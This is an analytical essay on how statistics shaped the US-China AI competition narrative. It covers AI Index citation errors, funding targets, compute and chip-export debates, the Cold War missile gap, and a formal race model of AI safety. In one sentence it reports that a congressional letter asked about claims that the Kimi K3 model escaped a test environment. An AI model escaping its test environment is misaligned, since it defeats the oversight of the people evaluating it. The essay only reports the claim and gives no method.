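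Ding compared China and the United States on scientific and technological inputs and outputs, on the layers of the industry (the foundations, the core technology and the applications), and on separate fields such as computer vision and language processing. He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology. A month later, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) presented Ding's view to Fortune's readers as a challenge to the conventional wisdom.

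The commissioners had described the threat before Ding spoke. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), co-chair Thea Lee opens by saying that China had adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The other co-chair, Robin Cleveland, then describes "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of linking commercial production and university research to military programmes. Neither cited a statistic about AI. Lee did cite one for batteries, a Chinese plan to triple production capacity, but for AI she relied on China's stated goal.

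Lee also warned that the technologies under discussion could give America's adversaries "asymmetric advantages" over superior conventional weapons. In its annual report, published that November, the commission similarly warned that Chinese uses of AI could undermine American economic leadership and "provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare" (quoted in TechNode, 2019).

Ding's finding and the commissioners' warning are compatible, because a country can be behind in AI technology and still find dangerous uses for it. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the commissioners ignored him. But his correction could have only a limited effect, because it answered the claim that China was about to overtake America, while the commissioners were worried about what China intended to do with AI.

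### The $32 billion request

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for far more than Hurd and Kelly had. The commissioners complained of low federal research funding in their 2019 interim report, and in March 2020 they proposed doubling funding for civilian AI research to about $2 billion in the next fiscal year. In their final report of March 2021, they used composite indexes to compare the two countries. They asked Congress to double the civilian research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. They also wanted at least $8 billion a year for defence research on AI by 2025.

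The $32 billion is the end of a doubling series that starts at $2 billion:

$$2 \times 2^4 = 32 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

The commissioners' $32 billion target was six to nineteen times CSET's estimate of Chinese government spending on civilian AI research in 2018, which was $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Even if Chinese spending had doubled or tripled by 2021, the target would still have been well above it. The commissioners were not trying to match a Chinese budget, and the argument for $32 billion did not depend on the false $70 billion figure, though someone who believed that figure might have thought the target modest.

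In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, published a policy roadmap in which they endorsed spending $32 billion a year on civilian AI research and credited the target to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. By then the 2021 indexes that had accompanied the target were out of date, and the release of ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind in language models. Congress had appropriated nothing close to that amount.

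### Last year's percentages in this year's news

Some coverage of Stanford's 2026 AI Index used figures from the 2025 edition. On April 19, 2026, The Next Web reported that China had 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents and 23.2 percent of its AI publications. The figures in the 2026 edition are 74.2 and 17.8 percent.

Both of the older figures describe 2023 and come from the previous edition. The first is China's share of patents granted, which appears in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), the web page for that edition's research chapter. The second is the share of publications. But the citation shares in the same paragraph of The Next Web's article come from the new edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

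| Share of world total | 2025 edition (data for 2023) | 2026 edition (data for 2024) | The Next Web, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, China | 69.7% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| AI papers, China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| Citations, China | 22.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Citations, United States | 13.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The two chapters share a title and a website, so the writer probably had both open or found the wrong one in a search. The errors don't favour either country, since they make China's share of patents 4.5 points too low and its share of papers 5.4 points too high. The second error removes an apparent fall in China's share of papers that was mostly due to missing data on authors' countries. The Next Web also wrote that Chinese entities had "filed" the patents, although Stanford counts granted patents.

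The summary on the aggregator site daily.dev, *Stanford AI Index 2026*, repeated both old percentages and the word "filings", so a reader who compared the two pages would have found that they agreed. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gave the correct percentages, so they were available to anyone writing that month.

Mixing editions produced a worse error in the count of notable models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for advancing the state of the art, having historical importance or drawing many citations. The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while America's had grown more modestly. China's output doubled only if an early count is compared with a later one. The 15 came from the 2025 edition, which listed 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. Epoch later added many more models for that year, bringing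 its world total to 98. Stanford's April text put the 2025 counts at 50 American and 30 Chinese models, but added that releases had declined in all major regions.

Stanford then made a related mistake. A later copy of the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), uses Epoch's data from April 22 instead of February 12 and raises the 2025 counts to 59 American and 35 Chinese models. The world total for 2025 rises from 95 to 102, above the 98 for 2024, but the overview still states that developers released fewer notable models than in the year before.

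### One analyst becomes "some experts"

On August 13, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about CAISI. His letter describes Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind" the American frontier (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The letter's next sentence ends with a footnote to a CNN article.

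That article is John Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, an explainer about Moonshot's new model. It attributes the three-to-six-month estimate to one person, Wei Sun of the market research firm Counterpoint, who said that the gap "varies significantly by task". It also quotes an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar who doubted that Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier in real-world work. The letter omits both the qualification and the doubt. The estimate appears again in a question to the secretary, this time as something that "some experts believe".

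CAISI had published estimated lags of about eight months in May and six months in July, for other Chinese companies' models. Khanna was writing to the department that oversees CAISI but used a market analyst's figure. He may have had good reason, since neither official estimate covered Kimi K3, and the joint British and American assessment of that model tested only its hacking abilities. The figure was also probably right, because Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's scale, in the middle of Sun's range.

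In his letter, Khanna used the short lag to ask for more testing and a better-run CAISI, although a narrow gap is usually used to argue for building faster. He complained that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked how the department would respond to reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment.

### Who gained from the figures

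Technology companies used claims about an AI race to ask for specific benefits. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American developers needed a legal right to train models on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones did not, the company wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors, so it had a direct interest in securing that right. The same submission asked for federal protection from state AI laws.

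In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a measure, the "electron gap". In a letter to the White House science office, the company said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. It asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year and to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. OpenAI was then planning some of the largest data centres in the world.

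The ratio of more than eight to one is accurate but is weak evidence about AI. Wind and solar made up over 80 percent of the Chinese total, and on average they produce only a fraction of their rated output. The new plants also supply factories, homes and electric cars, and their combined capacity is about fifteen times the International Energy Agency's figure for all of China's data centres.

Still, electricity was a better measure than startup funding had been in 2017, because data centres need power and American developers were struggling to get it for new sites. But the difference between the two countries does not measure how much power America needs, since a shortage in Texas would be just as serious if China had built nothing.

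High estimates of Chinese spending made defence agencies' own budgets look small. Lieutenant General Jamieson compared the Air Force's estimates of Chinese spending with American spending in her 2018 speech, and the $8 billion a year that the commission requested would have gone to the Pentagon. Hurd and Kelly counted DARPA's plan to invest more than $2 billion in AI as progress in the same contest. The agencies also had military reasons to want AI, so it is impossible to say how much of any budget came from such comparisons.

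Chinese state media benefited from the same statistics that worried Americans. One sentence in *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's summary of the 2026 AI Index, gave the United States the lead in top models and high-impact patents, and China the lead in publications, citations, patent output and industrial robots. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) opened with the second half of that sentence. On April 20 the Pakistani broadcaster ARY published *China tops AI patents, publications in new Stanford report* (ARY News, 2026), which lists the same four items in the same order. It also says the report came out "on Monday", which was true when Xinhua wrote it the week before.

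Xinhua's selection flattered China but was not false. Lynch had made it easy by heading the passage "The Lead Evaporates", which American readers could take as a warning and Chinese readers as a success, based on the same figures.

A statistic that favours America can also be used as a warning. The Next Web compared the 23-to-1 ratio in private investment with the 2.7 percent performance gap and concluded that the results should unsettle anyone who thought American dominance durable. On that reading, America's higher spending counts against it. Opponents of a pause in AI development can instead use the ratio to argue that a country so far ahead in investment has the most to lose from stopping. Kimi K3 also drew differing responses. Liu reported that the model had renewed doubts about whether export controls worked, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on Chinese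 companies that copied American models.

### Whether the numbers built the story

If the AI arms race narrative had depended on the figures, it should have weakened when they changed. The table lists three changes alongside prominent statements that followed.

| What changed | What officials or advocates said afterwards |
|---|---|
| The United States regained the lead in startup funding in 2018 | November 2019: the China commission warned of an "asymmetrical advantage in warfare" |
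| CSET put Chinese government AI research at a few billion dollars in December 2019 | March 2021: the AI commission described the gap as "closing quickly" |
| America's lead in private investment grew from about 9 to 1 in 2023 to about 12 to 1 in 2024 | July 2025: the White House declared a "race to achieve global dominance"; October 2025: OpenAI introduced the "electron gap" |

The language about an AI race did not become calmer after any of these changes. The China commission's rhetoric grew stronger, from the 2019 warning to its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. But these are a few conspicuous documents. A proper test would count race language in all hearings and speeches before and after each change, and separate the effect of the statistics from the effects of the trade war, the pandemic and ChatGPT.

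The change of measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the people who cited power plants in 2025 were not the ones who had cited startup funding in 2018, so no single group of advocates replaced a failed statistic with a new one. There were enough measures that someone could always find one with China ahead.

The order of events counts more heavily against the idea that numbers created the narrative. CB Insights did not publish its 48 percent until early 2018. By November 2017 Paul Scharre was already describing AI as "a key area of strategic competition" in his preface to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of the Chinese military's plans for AI. His evidence was an American research plan, the Chinese plan of July 2017 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In January 2018 Carter (2018), in *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies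 and their Implications for U.S. National Security*, took AI to a House Armed Services subcommittee in a list with cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons, electronic warfare and quantum computing. Congress was already worried about most of that list. (One statistic did come earlier, the White House's 2016 count of "deep learning" papers, but it concerned research and not an arms race.)

American officials also had evidence of Chinese military interest in AI that did not depend on statistics about national shares. In a report for CNAS (2019), Gregory Allen found that most of China's leaders regarded greater military use of AI as inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively, and that Chinese companies already exported armed autonomous vehicles. Allen also found people in China who were worried, including Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, who said at Davos in 2019 that global competition over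 AI could lead to war.

China's declared aims and the military rivalry would probably have produced the arms race narrative without any of the headline statistics. Lee and Cleveland came close to demonstrating this directly in their opening remarks, where they made the whole case without using a headline statistic.

But legislators can't tell from a plan for 2030 what to do about this year's budget. The figures supplied deadlines and amounts, such as claims that China would pass America "by the end of 2018" or had added eight times as much power. These made it easier to ask for immediate action. In Roll Call's headline, for example, the date was the only new information.

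Some figures also reduced alarm. According to Axios, American AI executives and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within a week, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American model, which the company denied. The measured lag seems to have influenced how worried people were from month to month, which counts of papers and patents never did. But people were reacting to a model that anyone could try, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the model itself.

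### Why weak figures last

Political scientists have studied the same problem in fields with much worse data. Peter Andreas and Kelly Greenhill edited *Sex, Drugs, and Body Counts* (2010), a book about statistics on trafficking, crime and war. They argue that a number gives a claim an appearance of scientific authority, and that officials, campaigners and journalists who need attention or money have reason to repeat a large one without asking where it came from. One of the book's cases is the war in Bosnia. For years, many people repeated a wartime figure of 200,000 or more dead. Researchers who later collected the victims' names found about 100,000.

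Andreas and Greenhill's account fits the $70 billion figure well. The Air Force never published its method, Chinese budgets were partly secret, and for more than a year no one offered doubters a detailed alternative.

It fits the other cases less well, because those figures were easy to check. In Bosnia, researchers had to document the deaths one by one, whereas here anyone could have spent a few minutes opening Hurd and Kelly's footnotes, comparing two editions of the AI Index or reading the CNN article behind Khanna's letter. Secrecy therefore can't be the reason. The incentives that Andreas and Greenhill describe do apply, in a milder form. A writer gains little from checking a number that supports an accepted story, and loses nothing if it is wrong. Hurd and Kelly could have corrected their chart without changing any of their recommendations.

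The form of a correction may also matter. Ding replaced a simple claim with three comparisons that had different answers, and the press could report his conclusion but not his method. CSET's researchers replaced $70 billion with "a few billion dollars", and newspapers as far away as Malaysia reported that China might be spending far less than people had thought. The researchers had very low confidence in the range behind that phrase, but an editor could omit that caveat as easily as the assumptions behind the $70 billion figure.

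## Whether better numbers would have changed decisions about competition

A better figure helps a government only if some value it could take would change what the government does. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Suppose an official has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the true state of the world $s$. The official gives each state a probability $p(s)$ and each result a value $U(a,s)$. Learning the true state before choosing is then worth

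$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_a U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s),$$

the average result of choosing with the figure, minus the best the official can expect without it. If the same action is best in every state, the difference is zero and even a perfect figure is worth nothing.

### Advice for a country that is behind, level or ahead

The AI arms race narrative can place the United States behind China, level with it or ahead, and people have given advice based on each assumption. OpenAI thought the country was behind in electricity and asked for more power plants. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence saw China closing the gap and asked for more research funding. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang wrote in November 2026 that American laboratories led by six to nine months and had roughly seven times China's computing power, and he advised pulling further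 ahead.

*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony to a House committee from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia telling the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Shortly afterwards he said that China was "nanoseconds behind". The witness thought the American lead in chips was large and growing, and wanted Congress to stop Nvidia from selling its H200 chip to China. Jeffrey Ding also saw a lasting American lead in his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), but he advised senators to keep calm and spend more on helping businesses adopt AI.

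| Reading | Advice on spending and building | Advice on selling chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | OpenAI, 2025: build far more power plants | Huang, before his revision: sell |
| Level or close | AI commission, 2021: keep doubling research funding | Huang, after his revision: sell |
| Ahead | Wang, 2026: pull further ahead; Ding, 2023: keep calm and fund adoption | FDD, 2026: don't sell |

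Everyone in the middle column except Ding wants America to build or spend more on AI itself. That advice could be right in all three cases, since a country may want to catch up when it is behind and stay in front when it is ahead. But then the spending has to be justified by what the power plants or grants would cost and achieve, not by the gap.

Some politicians' arguments about AI competition neither cite nor depend on an estimate of who leads now. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation, and Senator Chuck Schumer warning that if America falls behind on AI "we will fall behind everywhere".

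Advice on chips does vary with how people judge America's AI lead, though not consistently. Huang thought the lead was slight or already lost and wanted to sell chips. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, also thought the lead was in danger, but wanted Congress to go beyond the chip controls it was preparing.

The table collects different people with different interests, so it can't show that any of them would ignore a new figure. Huang's case comes closest to a test, because he changed his reading but kept his position. However, Nvidia stood to gain from the sales whichever reading was correct.

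Who appears to be ahead also depends on what is compared. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight parts of the AI industry. It rates China ahead in raw materials, energy and connected devices, and level in AI models. It rates China behind in chips, cloud computing and applications, and slightly behind in communications networks.

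### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), Belfield and Ruhl use this "missile gap" as a warning about AI. Relying on a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, they report that a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed the development and deployment of these weapons.

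*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian, gives 10 to 25 launchers, not Ellsberg's four. His number probably comes from later evidence, since an estimate from 1963 or after, also published by the Office of the Historian, says that the Soviets deployed their first-generation missile on only four launchers. Four may well be closer to the truth than the 1961 estimate. The American number is about right, because the Pentagon counted 42 missiles in mid-1961.

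Even an estimate of 10 to 25 was a very large correction. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each agency had expected a year earlier.

| Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
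| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The joint forecast for 1963 was fairly accurate. Analysts later estimated that there were 105 to 120 operational launchers in October of that year, plus about 15 at a test site.

The American build-up did not slow. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after September 23, 1961, Robert McNamara proposed raising the number of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles from 122 to 1,887 by mid-1967. McNamara (1963) reported to NATO that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in 24 months. Time's *Defense* quotes him telling senators that the warheads' explosive power had more than doubled too.

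McNamara's draft planned for 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles in 1967. When McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, listed the American arsenal, it had exactly 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers. This is a useful comparison because he had set the plan before he absorbed the correction. The draft still credited the Soviets with 25 to 50 launchers, and LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, was already objecting to a version that McNamara had circulated on August 29. Six years of better intelligence changed neither total. (The Pentagon did drop a plan to make 100 of the Minuteman missiles mobile.)

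The correction had little effect because McNamara had based the force on the targets that American forces might have to destroy in 1967 after surviving a Soviet attack, rather than on the current number of Soviet missiles. His list had 1,350 to 2,200 targets. Between 450 and 1,300 of them were sites for intercontinental missiles, nearly all of which the Soviets had yet to build. The September estimate corrected the count for 1961, but it still said that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and it declined to give a number for any date after mid-1963.

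McNamara also planned for bad outcomes. He noted that America would have about 850 intercontinental missiles in mid-1964, enough to match the Soviet force even under the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast. In 1967 he said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". A correction to the best estimate can change such a plan only if it also makes the worst case less bad.

Better intelligence may still have limited the total. The armed services had asked for 3,569 missiles by 1967, almost twice as many as McNamara proposed. He refused mainly because the extra weapons would destroy few additional targets, but he would have found it harder to refuse if everyone had still believed the Air Force's 1960 forecast. The 1961 plan also called for a Minuteman force of 1,200 by mid-1969. Gordon (1963) questioned the need for more than 950 in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson,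 December 9*. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara later recommended staying at 1,000 and fitting some of them with several warheads each.

The events of 1961 make Belfield and Ruhl's argument less convincing, but they can't refute it, because it concerns intelligence that might have arrived earlier, before the United States had developed these missiles. When accurate intelligence did arrive, it didn't delay anything McNamara had already planned. Better intelligence would probably have to come before a programme has a budget and a list of targets to have the effect Belfield and Ruhl hope for.

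### Measuring adoption instead of invention

In Senate testimony four years after he appeared before the China commission, Ding proposed measuring a country's capacity for diffusion, which he argued is a better guide to long-term economic growth than its capacity to invent. A technology makes a country richer when businesses across the economy use it, and they can use inventions from abroad. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated elsewhere. He also cites a study in which measures of how widely information about new products had spread tracked later productivity better than research spending and patenting did. He argues that people overrated the Soviet Union because they judged it by its inventions.

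The testimony draws on a study that Ding published the same year in the Review of International Political Economy. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into measures of invention and measures of diffusion, then averaged each country's world ranks in each group.

| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to invent | 13.8 | 11.9 |
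| Capacity for diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |

The United States and China are two places apart in the ranking for invention and 20 apart in the ranking for diffusion. China is also well behind on other measures. It ranked 83rd in an index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States. More than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. In the United States, 159 universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

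These measures have weaknesses too. Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group, and averaging ranks ignores the size of the gaps between countries' scores. The count of universities with conference papers seems to measure research more than adoption. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, and access to the internet or cloud computing is only a rough guide to how readily firms will use language models. Still, China's two averages are 33 places apart, so moving one or two indicators between groups probably wouldn't remove the difference.

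Ding overestimated how far China lagged in invention. Sixteen months before DeepSeek released R1, he repeated an earlier judgement that Chinese language models trailed their international competitors by "years, not months". That mistake doesn't damage his main argument, and may even help it, because a lead in invention is worth less if it disappears quickly. More recent evidence on adoption is mixed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026 that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But many of the people downloading them are foreign developers, so the figure is a poor measure of how many Chinese factories or hospitals use AI.

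Ding limits his claim to economic competition and accepts that measures of invention may rightly come first when the concern is military power, prestige or control of supply chains. A general could therefore accept all of his figures and still worry about a Chinese breakthrough. Ding adds that an army can be first to field a new system and still be slow to spread it through its units.

Measuring diffusion does change the advice. Hurd and Kelly looked at research budgets and recommended more research funding. Ding recommended supporting community colleges and services that help small firms use AI, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. But his advice depends much more on what he chose to measure than on the size of the gap with China. A small manufacturer in Ohio would gain as much from those services if China ranked 20th in diffusion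 instead of 47th.

### Computing power

Computing power is a more promising measure of a country's position than papers or patents. Developers can't train a large model without chips, outsiders can see data centres in satellite images, and governments can restrict chip exports. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

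Epoch AI counted 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China in March 2025, according to the website *US vs China*. The ratio is almost eight to one, but the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. If Epoch had found 20 percent of American capacity and 10 percent of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be about four to one. If those percentages were reversed, it would be more than 15 to one. The United States leads in both cases, so errors of this size would not change a decision that depends only on which country is ahead.

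*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each Horinger building in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could rem, and from that worked out the electrical power available for computing. They used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips the buildings contained. They estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Their 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

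The percentage also depends on the unit and the date. The table's power figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The last row uses a different Epoch AI page, probably a later update, which gives Colossus 2 a higher capacity.

| Measure | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's size relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
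| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | about 1,130,000 | 7% |
| Electrical power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Computing power, other page | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5% |

Horinger looks much larger in megawatts because Huawei's chips do less computing with each unit of electricity.

The gap can also be measured in time. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026, but China's best models have usually been well under a year behind. A country can therefore be much further behind in its largest data centre than in its models, which is a reason not to estimate one lag from the other.

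A single site is also a poor guide to a national total, since China could have many medium-sized ones. But Huawei's sales suggest that the American lead is not just a matter of concentration. By March 2026 it had sold an estimated 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 of an H100. Together they come to

$$907{,}000 \times 0.76 \approx 690{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents},$$

which is only about 60 percent of Colossus 2.

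Counting computing capacity by location assigns what Chinese companies rent abroad to the countries that host it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity.

Other omissions make China look stronger than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so developers get less from the chips than their peak speed suggests. National totals also include computing that has little to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that such models probably account for less than half of the world's total.

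Today's capacity doesn't show how fast each country can add more. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge expansion of electricity generation could help it narrow the gap. But for now, chips limit China more than electricity does. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

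### The dispute over the H200

Measurement has mattered most in decisions about chip exports, partly because the rules set numerical limits. The 2022 controls covered chips above certain speeds. Nvidia designed the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, to fall below one of those limits, and the government rewrote the limits in 2023 to cover it. Under such a rule, a chip's measured performance can decide whether a company may ship it, regardless of the gap between American and Chinese models.

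That gap was part of the debate over whether to relax the rules. By January 2026 the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The FDD witness opposed the decision, citing an estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The witness also quoted an Alibaba scientist who saw at most a 20 percent chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese within five years.

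The testimony treated Chinese spending as a sign of weakness, citing nearly $70 billion in new chip subsidies as evidence of Xi Jinping's "deep frustration". In 2018, Americans had cited the Air Force's figure of $70 billion for Chinese spending as evidence that China was winning.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the most useful number for the decision. It estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so three million would equal 37 Horingers, or more than four times all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. If Huawei had been able to make that many equivalent chips in a few months, the sale would have changed little and the case against it would have been much weaker, so this figure could affect the decision.

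It doesn't need to be precise to do so. The Council also says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That implies a present gap of more than 200 to one, using Nvidia's 2027 output. Somala and Bye estimate a gap of 25 to one. The two estimates probably cover different years or count different chips, but under either, three million H200s would be a very large addition to China's supply.

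The effect of a sale also depends on whether American chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. If Chinese companies bought H200s instead of Huawei chips, the sale could slow Huawei down. Supporters hoped for this when they spoke of making China "addicted" to American technology. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) provides evidence against such replacement. A company that can't meet demand at home will probably sell every chip it makes, so imported chips would mostly add to China's total.

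A market share is less helpful here. Chan told the House committee that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. American rules had removed many of Nvidia's chips from the market, which would have raised the Chinese share even if Huawei's output had stayed the same. Opponents of export controls can still cite the increase as proof that the controls helped Huawei.

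The lag between the two countries' models supports both sides equally well. Chan put it at "several months or more". From this he concluded that export controls had slowed Chinese developers by limiting their computing power, but were only a partial solution, because Chinese laboratories had "managed to trail closely behind" despite them. He wanted to keep the controls and put most of the government's effort elsewhere. The Council also thought Chinese models were behind, and wanted to keep the restrictions because it feared that H200s would help Chinese laboratories close the gap.

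Both sides can use the same number because the measured lag combines two quantities:

$$\text{measured lag} = \text{lag without controls} + \text{delay caused by controls}.$$

A seven-month lag is consistent with the controls having caused six months of delay or none. Measuring the lag to the nearest week would not show which was true. Congress would need an estimate of how far Chinese models would advance with more chips. The closest thing to an experiment would be to compare the lag before and after a large delivery of H200s, but by then the government would already have made the decision the estimate was meant to inform.

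## Whether better numbers would have made AI development safer

The value-of-information formula assumes that only the official reacts to the figure. On that assumption, a correct figure may be useless but can't do harm, because the official can ignore it. In a race, the rival also reads the figure and reacts to it, so a correct figure can leave both sides worse off.

### A race in which safety costs speed

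Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016) for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions take time, so a team's score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

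Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e=0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e=1$ thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A leads team B by $D$ and both know it. B can win only if it keeps less safety than A by more than the lead:

$$c_B - s_B > c_A - s_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_B < s_A - D.$$

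If B undercuts A by just enough to win, it can expect a payoff slightly below $s_A - D$. If it lets A win, it can expect $(1-e)s_A$. Undercutting therefore pays when

$$s_A - D > (1-e)\,s_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_A > \frac{D}{e}.$$

So A can keep safety of at most $D/e$, or complete safety if its lead is at least $e$. More safety than that would give B a reason to overtake, and A would gain nothing from the added risk of choosing less.

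If $e$ is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6 and leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 allows safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Nobody has measured $D$ or $e$ for the United States and China, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the true lead is 0.3 but both teams believe it is 0.1. A cuts its safety to 0.2, although it would have won with 0.6, and doubles the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent. The opposite mistake lowers the risk. If the true lead is 0.1 but A believes it is 0.3, A keeps its safety at 0.6, and B, which knows the true lead, wins with safety just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50 percent, instead of the 80 percent it would have been if A had known the true lead.

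By this reasoning, it is more dangerous for a leader to overrate its rival than to underrate it. Americans who believed the $70 billion figure for Chinese AI spending were overrating their rival. But the figure was for spending, not capability, and there is no evidence that any developer dropped a safety test because of it.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If enmity, $e$, rises from 0.5 to 1, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of only 0.3, the same as if the lead had halved. The arms race narrative, in which one side wins and the other loses, implies that $e$ is close to 1, and a better estimate of the lead would not correct that.

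### When more knowledge adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all the teams' capabilities. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and some maximum. The table applies their formulas to two teams. With a maximum of 2, the difference in capability between the teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

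| Enmity | Maximum capability | Chance of disaster: teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

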